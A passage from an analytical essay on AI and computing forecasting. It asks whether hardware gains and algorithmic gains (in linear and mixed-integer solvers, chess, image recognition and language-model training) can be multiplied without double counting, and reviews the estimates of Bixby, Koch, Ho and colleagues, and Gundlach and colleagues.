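- The 2008 card actually reached about 620 billion, which lowers the gain to 178×.
- The cards cost $650 and $3,000, so throughput per dollar rose only 38×. The newer card dates from 2017, so this took nine years.
- The 2008 card used 32-bit numbers and the newer one 16-bit numbers. At 2× for the halving, 19× remains.

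The second participant stopped at 38× and concluded that graphics chips were improving more slowly than Moore's law. Doubling every two years gives 23× in nine years, which is slower than 38× but slightly faster than the precision-adjusted 19×. Doubling every 18 months would give 64×, which is faster than both. The conclusion therefore depends on whether one adjusts for precision and which doubling time one uses for Moore's law.

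A participant in another online debate, around the start of 2022, made a more careful forecast. They gave a probability of about 65% that AI chips would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028. About 2× would come from process technology, measured in transistor switches per joule, and about 5× from better matrix units for low-precision arithmetic. These factors can be multiplied because the first reduces the energy per switch and the second reduces the number of switches per operation.

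The other participant expected AI performance to grow roughly in proportion to transistor density times clock speed, unless designs changed substantially. The two disagreed about what limits a chip's performance. If power is the limit, extra transistors help only to the extent that each one uses less energy, which is why the first participant allowed only a 2× gain from process technology. The other argued that chips could make good use of more transistors by running each one at a more efficient speed.

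The A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time of that debate, did 0.78 trillion 16-bit dense operations per joule. The B200 of 2024 does about 2.3 trillion, a gain of 2.9×. Comparing the A100 at 8 bits with the B200 at 4 bits doubles the gain to 5.8×, assuming that the B200's throughput doubles with each halving of precision. Measured in doublings, Nvidia had therefore achieved slightly under half of a 10× gain at equal precision, or about three-quarters if the move to 4 bits counts. But the A100 could also do 4-bit integer arithmetic, and compared with that speed, the B200's gain at 4 bits is again 2.9×. Counting the move to 4 bits as a gain assumes that models can now use 4-bit numbers where they previously needed 8-bit ones, which is partly due to better algorithms.

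## Have algorithms improved independently of hardware?

To measure an algorithm's gain separately from hardware, researchers can run an old program and a new one on the same machine. The best measurements come from optimisation software, because companies have kept old versions that still run. Researchers can't tell from these comparisons whether anyone would have found the new methods if machines had not improved. People who say that algorithms have advanced "independently of hardware" usually have good evidence that the two gains can be measured separately, but much weaker evidence that they have separate causes.

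### The 43-million-fold speed-up

Linear programming finds the cheapest or most profitable plan within a set of limits, when the costs and limits are all weighted sums of the amounts chosen. An early example was finding the cheapest diet that would meet a soldier's nutritional needs. *Solving Linear Programs* (Grötschel, 2013) reports that a version with 77 unknown quantities and nine requirements took 120 person-days on desk calculators in 1947. In the field's best-known estimate, Grötschel also estimated that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and programs of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, a speedup of roughly 43 million times. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

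The 43,000 appears to come from Robert Bixby, who founded two companies that sell such software and whose slides Grötschel used in his lecture. Bixby's *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015) describes a production-planning problem with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. He solved it with three versions of the program CPLEX on the same type of computer, a 2 GHz Pentium 4.

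| Version of CPLEX | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 29.8 days | 1× |
| 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480× |
| 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500× |

So the 82 years was calculated, not measured. It is almost exactly 1,000 times 29.8 days, which suggests that it is the old program's time on the newer machine, multiplied by an estimate of how much faster processors had become. A typical 1988 computer probably couldn't have loaded the problem. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues mention that a problem of about this size was the largest that one of Bixby's computers, with 512 megabytes of memory, could handle in 1999.

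Bixby kept the hardware fixed, so the 43,000 contains no gain from processors and the calculation doesn't count anything twice. But the figure comes from one unusually favourable problem. Bixby (2002) concluded that machines and algorithms had each made linear programming about 1,000 times faster since the late 1980s. Large problems also tend to gain more than small ones. Between 1997 and 2001, CPLEX became 2.3 times as fast on average, but more than 20 times as fast on problems with over 500,000 constraints. Multiplying a hardware gain by 43,000 would therefore overstate the speedup for a small problem.

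"Algorithms" is also a loose name for what improved. Bixby notes that the production-planning runs used the primal simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, so the gain came from better ways of carrying out an old method.

### Whole numbers and a disputed factor

Many plans need whole numbers, since an airline can't send half a plane. Mixed-integer programming adds this requirement to linear programming, which makes problems much harder. A solver usually starts by ignoring the requirement and solving the ordinary linear program. If the answer is 3.5 planes, the solver splits the problem into two versions, one with at most three planes and one with at least four, and solves each. It keeps splitting, but drops any version that cannot beat the best whole-number plan found so far.

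Bixby estimates that CPLEX became 29,530 times as fast at such problems between its 1991 and 2007 versions. Koch and colleagues report that Andrea Lodi compared the same two versions and found the later one 67.9 times as fast. Both tests stopped a program after 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. In that time, the 1991 version solved 15% of the problems and the 2007 version solved 67%. Counting a problem that would have taken the old version a year as 30,000 seconds in the average makes the measured gain far too small.

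Bixby instead multiplied the gains from each version to the next. The time limit distorts these smaller steps less, because neighbouring versions can solve more of the same problems. But the average gain at each step may come from different problems, with early versions speeding up easy ones and later versions speeding up hard ones. The product of these averages may then be larger than the gain on any single problem. Hernandez and Brown, who used Bixby's data as a precedent for their own work, add that he headed Gurobi, a company that sells this software, and so had an incentive to show rapid progress.

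*The Mathematics of László Lovász*, a 2023 survey, describes the speed-up of CPLEX and Gurobi from 1990 to 2019 as "independent of the hardware speedup". This is a fair description of how people measured it, but it doesn't establish how much the programmers benefited from better computers.

### A controlled comparison

Koch and colleagues compared the best programs of about 2001 with the best of about 2020. For each problem they took the fastest result from any program of the period, because no single program was fastest on every problem. They estimated the hardware gain by running the old software on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern Intel i7, which was about 20 times as fast. They then ran both the old and the new software on the i7.

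| Type of problem | Hardware | Algorithms | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 20× | 9× | 180× |
| Mixed-integer programs | 20× | 50× | 1,000× |

The two gains can be multiplied here even if they affect each other. The hardware factor is the old software's speedup from the old machine to the new one, and the algorithmic factor is the speedup from old to new software on the new machine. When the factors are multiplied, the old software's time on the new machine cancels, leaving the total speedup from old software on the old machine to new software on the new machine. The totals are still approximate, because Koch and colleagues measured the two factors on different problems. In nine direct comparisons of these two combinations, gains ranged from 33× to almost 44,000×.

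The split between hardware and algorithms is less certain than the total. The two-by-two test is incomplete because the new programs won't run on a 32-bit Pentium III, so the algorithmic gain can't be measured on the old machine. The old programs mostly used one processor core, while the new ones could use up to eight. Some of the 50× algorithmic gain therefore comes from cores that the old software left idle, and would disappear on a single-core machine. The study itself doesn't double count, because its 20× hardware gain excludes those cores. But a forecaster who multiplied the growth in a chip's throughput across all its cores by 50 would count some of the benefit of the extra cores twice.

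Bixby says that 2015 software on a 1991 computer would be about 400 times as fast as 1991 software on a 2015 computer. He attributes a 1.1-million-fold speedup to software over that period, which implies a speedup of about 2,750-fold from hardware. The comparison assumes that the new software would gain as much on the old computer as on a new one. That is doubtful, because 2020 software is difficult to run on a 2001 machine.

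Gains from hardware and algorithms can also overlap, because both can save the same time. Most new methods in mixed-integer programming reduce the number of branches a program has to examine, and extra cores let it examine more branches at once. The old programs solved two of 339 test problems without branching, while the new ones solved 25, and those 25 leave no branches to divide among extra cores. Koch and colleagues say hardware and algorithms now support each other less than they did in the past.

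The 50× figure also leaves out much of the progress. The old programs could not solve 149 of the 240 problems in one standard collection within a day, even on the modern computer. The new programs solved those 149 in 104 seconds on average. Koch and colleagues declined to turn this into a speed-up because the result would depend on the time limit for the old programs. If each failure counted as the full time limit, the speed-up would be 37× with a one-hour limit and 335× with a 24-hour limit. If each failure counted as 100 times the 24-hour limit, it would be 8,125×.

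Other biases run in the opposite direction. Software companies tune their programs on these standard collections, which makes the new programs look better than they would on unfamiliar problems.

### How do other fields compare?

Katja Grace's 2013 survey looked at six fields. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* summarises her findings without updating them for later developments.

| Field | Progress up to 2013 | Contribution of hardware |
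|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 50 rating points a year for four decades | about half |
| Go | about one handicap stone a year for three decades | about half |
| Factoring large numbers | record grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades | unclear |
| Mixed-integer programming | speed doubled about every year | excluded |
| Boolean satisfiability | 5–15% a year in recent competitions | not stated |
| Machine learning | accuracy gains shrank steeply | not stated |

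Boolean satisfiability asks whether any combination of true and false values can make a logical formula true. Better algorithms have made solving these problems 5% to 15% faster each year, a rate at which speed doubles every 5 to 14 years. In mixed-integer programming, speed has doubled about every year. Algorithmic progress therefore has no single rate that a forecaster can multiply by Moore's law.

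Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware in many of these areas. She considered the estimates optimistic because people are more likely to notice and measure problems on which they are making progress. In satisfiability, for example, surveys that chose their test problems afterwards found much faster progress than the competitions did. AI Impacts has low confidence in the overall estimate.

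### What the 44-fold figure leaves out

The 44-fold cut in the operations needed to match the image-recognition network AlexNet does not include the 11-fold gain in hardware efficiency over the same years. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and their number is the same on any chip, so the whole factor of 44 comes from software. If training AlexNet cost $1,000 in 2012, a 44-fold cut in operations would reduce the cost to about $23, and operations that were 11 times cheaper would reduce it further to about $2, a 484-fold reduction in total.

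Hernandez and Brown also left out gains from lower numeric precision and from better use of each chip's peak speed, so neither can overlap with their 44×. The 484×, however, holds only if the new network uses the chip as fully as the old one did. Some of the more efficient networks have sparser connections, which need fewer operations but can leave more of a chip's capacity unused if it works best on dense grids of numbers, so the real saving in cost could be smaller.

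The 44× figure also depends on smaller choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its designers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30×. For the newer networks, Hernandez and Brown also replaced sudden cuts in the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, with a smoother schedule. This often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four, although it made little difference to final accuracy.

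Progress was faster in translation. Between 2014 and 2017, the operations needed to match an early neural translation system fell by a factor of 61, so efficiency doubled about every six months instead of every 16.

### Why does the target matter?

Chess shows how the choice of target changes the result. Michael Hippke tested old and new chess programs at different speeds, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano used the results to compare Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, from about two decades later. They chose a version of Stockfish without a neural network so that the computation used for training would not complicate the comparison.

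The modern program could have matched the 1995 winner with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. By that measure, hardware mattered much more. But if the target is the strength of a modern program, software seems to matter far more, because the old program cannot reach that strength with any practical amount of computation.

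The reversal happens because a chess program gains less from each successive increase in computation. Suppose an old program is rated 2,000 and gains 200 points from the first tenfold increase, 100 from the next and 50 from the one after. If its gains keep halving, its rating will approach 2,400 but never reach it. A new program reaches the same ratings with much less computation.

| Target rating | Old program needs | New program needs | Gain from software |
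|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | 10 units | 1 unit | 10× |
| 2,300 | 100 units | 2 units | 50× |
| 2,350 | 1,000 units | 2.5 units | 400× |
| 2,400 | more than any machine can supply | 4 units | no finite number |

If computation has become 1,000 times cheaper, the gain from hardware is 1,000× in every row. The gain from software is 10× in the top row and has no limit in the bottom row, although every row compares the same two programs. A forecaster can multiply the hardware gain by 10 to find the fall in the cost of playing at 2,200, or by 400 for 2,350. The 10× figure would understate progress at stronger levels of play, and the 400× figure would overstate it at weaker ones.

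The 149 unsolved optimisation problems belong in the bottom row. AlexNet's 44× has a similar limitation, because Hernandez and Brown counted only progress made after AlexNet first reached its accuracy. They suspect that earlier methods would have needed vastly more computation to reach it, so the gain from first making a task possible may be much larger than the gains that follow.

### Do hardware and algorithms share a cause?

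In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson asked why hardware and algorithms improve at such similar rates. He described the rates as "well within a factor of two", but this compares numbers of doublings, and a small difference in doublings can make a very large difference in the total gain. In one of the estimates he quoted, for simulating bodies that attract each other through gravity, the gain over 30 years was 10⁷ from hardware and 10¹⁰ from software. The gain from software was 1,000 times as large, with about 1.4 times as many doublings.

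Here is how the cases above compare.

| Case | Hardware doublings | Algorithm doublings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One production-planning problem, 1988–2003 | 10.0 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Linear programs, 2001–2020 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Mixed-integer programs, 2001–2020 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| 1995 championship chess, about 20 years | more than 10 | 5.6 | below 0.6 |

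Most of the ratios lie between a half and two. In satisfiability competitions, however, algorithms improved at only a seventh to two-fifths of the pace of Moore's law. The chess ratio would rise without limit if the target were modern playing strength. The similar rates of algorithmic and hardware progress need an explanation, but the choice of fields and targets may account for part of the similarity.

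Hanson considered four explanations:

1. Both are digital technologies, which suit formal reasoning. He objected that many other digital technologies improve more slowly.
2. Chip designers and programmers both benefit from better software tools. He doubted this because experts in the two fields don't usually give tools much of the credit.
3. Better algorithms are what make each new generation of chips possible. This didn't match what he had heard about chipmaking.
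4. Better hardware lets researchers test more ideas for algorithms. He found this the most plausible, and later added that some known algorithms may simply have to wait until machines are large enough to run them.

He used the fourth explanation to predict that algorithms that run in sequence would improve more slowly, because the speed of a single processor core had already stopped rising quickly. The number of cores was still growing, so he expected algorithms that can use many cores to keep improving at the same pace until growth in parallel hardware slowed too.

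Linear programming fits Hanson's prediction well. From 1987 to 2001, machines and algorithms each contributed a thousandfold gain, or about 64% a year. From 2001 to 2020, Koch and colleagues' figures imply gains of about 16% a year from hardware and 12% from algorithms. The simplex method is hard to divide among cores. Bixby said in 2015 that linear programming had made little progress since 2004, about when clock speeds stalled. But he also said that practitioners regarded it as a solved problem, which would give researchers less reason to work on it. The slowdown also began years before Hanson's prediction, so it is weaker evidence than a later slowdown would have been.

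Mixed-integer programming fits Hanson's theory less well. By Bixby's figures, growth was about 90% a year from 1991 to 2007 and about 58% a year from then until 2015, while growth in single-core speed slowed much more. Programs can examine branches in parallel, as the theory requires, but most of the new methods work by avoiding branches and would help a single core too. Koch and colleagues say that gains from hardware have "gone mostly stale" while the software continues to improve with every release. Hanson could reply that researchers test new methods on thousands of separate problems and can spread those tests across many cores. A full set of tests could then have kept getting faster even though each run hardly did.

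Some evidence suggests that certain algorithms become practical only after hardware improves. In 2008, researchers published a linear program with 29 million variables. The simplex method was unsuitable, and the known alternative needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, which few people had. The first solution came in 2009 and took 139 days. About a decade later, a computer with 88 cores and ample memory solved the same program in 16.5 hours.

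Another delay may have come at least partly from waiting for another algorithm rather than a faster chip. In the 1950s, Ralph Gomory developed cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. Bixby says that commercial programs made little use of this and related research until 1998, and that the new generation of programs relied partly on a fast, reliable method for ordinary linear programs. That method had matured only in 1994.

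### How much credit should hardware get?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, argues that much of the progress in AI software is due to hardware. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. More computation lets researchers run more experiments, tune the part of a chess program that judges positions, and train larger neural networks. It also makes methods that need a lot of computation worth developing. Shulman thinks forecasters should give computation the most attention because it has grown more than any other input.

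One objection is that a research team of constant size can find a better algorithm every year, so its contribution keeps growing while its annual labour stays the same. Comparing the growth of computing power with the growth of the workforce therefore doesn't show which contributed more. Shulman accepts that if the two had always grown together, the historical record couldn't be used to separate their effects. He relies instead on tests such as the chess comparison, and on sudden changes such as the end of Dennard scaling and the arrival of graphics chips that could run general programs.

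The chess comparison supports Shulman only when the target is an old level of performance. Critics asked whether a traditional search program could ever match AlphaGo, the neural-network system that beat top Go players, however much computation it had. A defender of Shulman's view replied that every algorithm works well over some range of computation. New algorithms extend that range, and the defender would credit hardware with the improvement that comes from then adding computation. But the added computation would have achieved little without the new algorithm, so crediting either one with the whole improvement is a convention.

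Even if Shulman is right, algorithmic gains that depend on hardware still count toward total progress. Suppose that half of the algorithmic doublings in mixed-integer programming would not have happened without better computers. The 50× from algorithms then splits into two factors of about 7.1, one that depended on hardware and one that didn't. An economist could credit hardware with 20 × 7.1, or about 140×, and algorithms with the other 7.1×, and the product would still be 1,000×. Double counting would occur only if someone multiplied that 140× by the full 50×, which gives about 7,100×.

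This dependence matters for forecasts. Suppose hardware achieves only half as many doublings over the next 20 years, a gain of about 4.5×. If algorithms were unaffected, they would contribute another 50×, for a total of about 220×. If the half of algorithmic progress that depends on hardware slowed in step with it, algorithms would contribute about 19×, for a total of about 84×.

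## Do language-model training gains multiply with compute?

A widely used estimate is that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed standard falls by almost two-thirds every year. Over about nine years, that compounds to a 22,000-fold reduction. Forecasters often multiply a figure like this by the growth in physical computation. The estimate counts operations, so it doesn't include gains from faster chips. But the 22,000-fold figure comes from a fitted curve, and no pair of models in the underlying data shows a gap that large. Later experiments also suggest that most of the gain exists only in large training runs.

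### Where does the 22,000-fold figure come from?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each had a score on one of three standard tests of next-word prediction. The score, called the loss, is lower when the model gives the correct word a higher probability.

Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from:

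L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the weights the model learns), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. A larger α or β means that extra parameters or extra text reduce the loss faster.

Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each token count for more every year, as if later researchers had used bigger models and more text than they did. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective text add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In their preferred version, better algorithms alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Pooling the ten best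 versions gave 7.8 months. Doubling every eight months means growing 2.8× a year, which people usually round to 3×.

The 22,000× figure comes from extrapolating the pooled rate over 2014 to 2023, which Ho and colleagues call naive. Physical computation grew about a million-fold over the same years, so the product is about 22 billion. Later writers often apply the 22,000× figure to 2012–2023, the period the test results cover, but doubling every eight months for eleven years would give about 93,000×.

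Algorithmic progress is a residual here, as productivity is in growth accounting. It is the improvement that growth in N and D can't explain, which the equation attributes to the passage of time. The equation also assumes that a year of progress saves the same proportion of computation in every run, however small. Ho and colleagues warn that this may be wrong, since some tricks stop working in larger models and some recent ones may do nothing for small models. They also tried three versions of the equation with other kinds of exponents, including exponents that change over time. These predicted held-out results almost as well as the preferred version, so the historical data can't settle whether gains depend on scale.

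### How much credit should scale get?

When algorithmic progress is measured as a residual, any error in the estimate subtracted carries over into the result. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises the concern that AI companies choose how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If the companies with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, some of the benefit of the algorithms is attributed to data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. The estimate is too high if companies with good algorithms can win with less data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithmic quality was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

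One comparison suggests that the published estimate is too high. Experiments that kept the algorithm fixed gave a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' historical fit gave 0.04. If the experimental value is right, extra text helps far more than the fit implied, and the estimated yearly rate of progress in using data falls by a factor of about nine.

The historical fit implies that data efficiency grew about 2.5× a year. Dividing the logarithm of that yearly gain by the factor of nine leaves about 1.1× a year. Over nine years, the total gain falls from roughly 3,300-fold to 2.5-fold. Whitfill calls the argument a first pass because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of model sizes in their data.

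If Whitfill's correction is even partly right, the 22-billion-fold product counts some of the effect of larger datasets twice. The equation would have underestimated how much those datasets reduced the loss, so the algorithmic factor would include some of the gain from data. Multiplying that factor by the growth in computation would then count that gain again.

### Do algorithmic improvements multiply with each other?

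Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can change the algorithm while holding everything else fixed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models with and without some of the main improvements of the past decade. They report each result as a compute-equivalent gain, which is 10× if the old method needs ten times as much computation as the new one to reach the same loss.

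They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by modern standards, and undid one improvement at a time.

| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the weights, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark the order of words | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer function for combining signals inside a layer | 1.17× |
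| A better schedule for the size of each adjustment | less than 1.05× |

Undoing several improvements together increased the computation needed by much less than multiplying these figures would predict. The separate gains from four changes made since 2017 multiply to 3.55×, but their measured joint gain was 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, whereas a Transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less computation than the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

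This is probably because engineers tune the parts of a modern model to work together. Removing one part makes the others work less well, so the measured loss is larger than the gain that part brought when researchers first introduced it. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform even worse than it did in a Model T.

The measured overlap depends on the method. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted to many training runs. Using individual runs, Gundlach and colleagues get 2.7× for the same four changes, much closer to the predicted 3.55×, and 5.9× for the whole step from the LSTM. Both methods give less than the product of the single gains, so a forecaster who multiplies the published gains of separate inventions will overstate the algorithmic growth rate, even before including hardware.

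Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates. The estimated gains are up to 2× from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, up to 3× from better training text, and about 1.6× from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives a generous total of about 76×, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

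### Which gains grow with scale?

To look for the missing progress, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers ranging from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs ranging from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They used the same collection of web text for all the models and tuned each type separately. The loss above an unavoidable 1.9 fell as a power of the computation used, C.

| Model | Remaining loss | Reduction from 10× more computation |
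|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 × C^−0.093 | 19% |
| Transformer in the style of 2017 | 74.9 × C^−0.089 | 19% |
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^−0.067 | 14% |

As they grow, the two Transformers improve at almost the same rate, so the changes made since 2017 save a similar proportion of computation at every size tested. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it needs 7.9 times as much computation as the modern Transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3, but 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

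By contrast, Ho and colleagues estimated that the gain from the Transformer was 7.2× in the largest runs and 6.6× in runs a thousand times smaller. Their estimate could vary only a little because their equation reduced a Transformer's predicted loss by the same percentage at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues identify a second gain that depends on scale, which comes from dividing computation better between model size and training text. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In a 2020 study, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra computation into larger models. In 2022, researchers who trained a model called Chinchilla found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, Kaplan's rule wasted almost no computation at 10¹⁹ operations.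 Switching to the newer rule would cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² operations and about 7 at 10²³. These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

The estimates below give the gain over an LSTM at 1.3 × 10²² operations, the training compute Gundlach and colleagues use for a notable model of 2023.

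| Source | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352× | 8.5 |
| Switching to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 1.9 |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360× | 11.7 |

The two scale-dependent gains account for 88% of the doublings. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same decade of algorithmic progress gives a total gain of about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give in ten years. Algorithms may therefore have improved faster than hardware for the companies that train the largest models, but not for a student with one graphics chip.

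The total of 3,360× is still less than 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokens, many small improvements or errors in their exponents could explain the difference. The real gap may be larger, because the two figures cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues spread their gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1× a year, but the 22,000× covers closer to nine years. Over eleven years, Ho and colleagues' rate gives a total about 28 times as large as 3,360×.

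### Why can the same models gain 63% a year or nothing?

When a gain depends on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old method is chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same recipe but 4.1 times as much computation as the year before, the historical growth rate for notable models.

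Each new model has the same 2× advantage over a dense Transformer, which uses all its parts for every token, so algorithmic progress by this measure is 0% a year. The advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even though nobody at the company has had a new idea.

The 63% follows from the different slopes of the two curves. Suppose a Transformer trained with C operations has a remaining loss of a₂ × C^−α₂. An LSTM trained with X operations has a remaining loss of a₁ × X^−α₁. Setting the two equal and solving for X gives the computation the LSTM needs to match the Transformer:

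X = constant × C^(α₂/α₁)

The compute-equivalent gain is X divided by C, so

gain = constant × C^b, where b = α₂/α₁ − 1

If C grows 4.1× a year, the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^b each year. Growth of 63% a year requires b = ln 1.63 ÷ ln 4.1, or about 0.35. The exponents from the experiments give similar values. For the modern Transformer, b is 0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1, or 0.39, which implies growth of 73% a year. For the 2017 version, b is 0.33, which implies 59%. Rounding in the exponents can shift these rates by several percentage points.

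Multiplying computation by this gain gives effective compute proportional to C × C^b, or C^(1+b). Both factors depend on C, so the product contains only one trend. The company's effective compute grows 6.7× a year (4.1 × 1.63) measured against LSTMs and 4.1× a year measured against dense Transformers. Both figures are correct for the same models. The first is larger because an LSTM improves less with extra operations, so it needs more of them to match each improvement in the Transformer.

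Mixing the two references would count the gain twice. With 4.1 times as much computation, the modern Transformer's remaining loss falls by about 12%. The same reduction on the LSTM's curve takes 6.7 times as much. But applying the 6.7× to the Transformer's curve gives a 16% reduction. This is too high because both the 6.7× and the steeper slope of that curve include the Transformer's better use of scale.

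The 3,360× is therefore a valid multiplier only in the sense that an LSTM would need about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations to match a good 2023 model that used 1.3 × 10²². It does not mean that a small 2023 model needed 3,360 times less computation than a small LSTM, or that the gain would have been as large if training runs had stopped growing.

### How far can the extrapolation be trusted?

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight of Nvidia's V100 chips. The training runs they use to fit the curves start at about 10¹⁶ operations, but their 3,360× estimate is for 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly 100,000 times beyond the range of the experiments. A small error in an exponent becomes a large error when extrapolated that far. If the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged,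 the total gain would be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. The upper end is higher than Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain holds in all of these cases, so it is more reliable than the total.

The test may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers but have done very little work on scaling up LSTMs. Better settings could make the LSTM's curve steeper and shrink the gap. Gundlach and colleagues tried one alternative, a two-layer LSTM, and it did worse than the single-layer version. But they trained on passages of only 128 tokens. Longer passages might have widened the gap, because Transformers are thought to handle them especially well.

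Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 20–50× for the same switch at around 10¹⁹ operations, which suggests that 77× is a little high for the models of 2017. But 20–50× is still several times the gain they measured in small models, so it supports the view that the advantage grows with scale.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared Llama and Qwen models and found that one slope fitted both families. That is consistent with the point above, because both families are Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues also found nearly parallel curves for older and newer Transformers. Multiplying a constant gain by compute may be a fair approximation within one architecture but a poor one when the architecture changes. If so, the yearly rate for 2012–2023 is a poor guide to any period without a change as large as the Transformer.

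The experiments also stop at methods from 2023 and cover only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, not the later training that teaches it to follow instructions or reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, though these models need more computation each time someone uses them. Nobody has shown whether that gain is the same for small and large models.

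### Did growing compute shape the algorithms?

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic gains have favoured large scales but question why. They start with the usual model, in which capability equals algorithmic quality A multiplied by training compute T. For contrast, they offer an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here the smaller of A and T limits what an algorithm can add. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving the algorithm further, even to an A of 1,000, adds nothing until someone builds a bigger computer.

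The past may have looked like this because researchers expected bigger computers. A company whose computing budget grows fourfold every year has good reason to look for methods that will work well at next year's scale, but little reason to look for ones that need a computer it will never have and so couldn't test. If computation stopped growing, researchers might put more effort into improving small runs, as academic groups with small budgets already do. This explanation is a more specific version of Hanson's suggestion that better hardware leads to better algorithms, adding that hardware also affects which kind of algorithm people look for.

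On this view, the exponent b describes what researchers chose to develop and isn't a permanent property of algorithms. Progress might slow when computation stops growing and then partly recover as researchers change direction. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it.

A figure elsewhere in their paper gives it some support. Between 2019 and 2026, the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700, which they attribute to algorithmic progress. That is about 2.5× a year for a fixed target that is now modest, much faster than Gundlach and colleagues' results for small runs would suggest. However, the figure measures training time rather than operations, so it can include fuller use of each chip as well as methods that need less arithmetic. GPT-2 was also already a Transformer, so the gain can't come from the switch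 from LSTMs to Transformers.

Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach and colleagues have shown "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. That seems too strong for experiments on models of up to 29 million parameters. The curves separate within the measured range, which is good evidence that the gain is not exactly equal at every scale, but the size of the effect in large models is still an extrapolation. Cunningham and colleagues also quote Gundlach and colleagues' rates as 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier, but the latest version of the study gives 2.1× at the frontier.

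Gains can also depend on scale when they come from repeated tuning, which Byrnes describes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Five rounds of tuning that each give a twofold saving would not multiply to 32×, because some of each saving only recovers efficiency lost when the hardware or model size last changed.

### What else does the algorithmic factor include?

Better training text is probably the largest source of "algorithmic" progress that isn't an algorithm. Ho and colleagues measured how much computation models needed, so a model that learned faster from cleaner text counts as more efficient. They say their method can't separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge arguing that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, a forecast that multiplies the yearly 3× by a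 separate factor for better data would count much of the progress in data twice.

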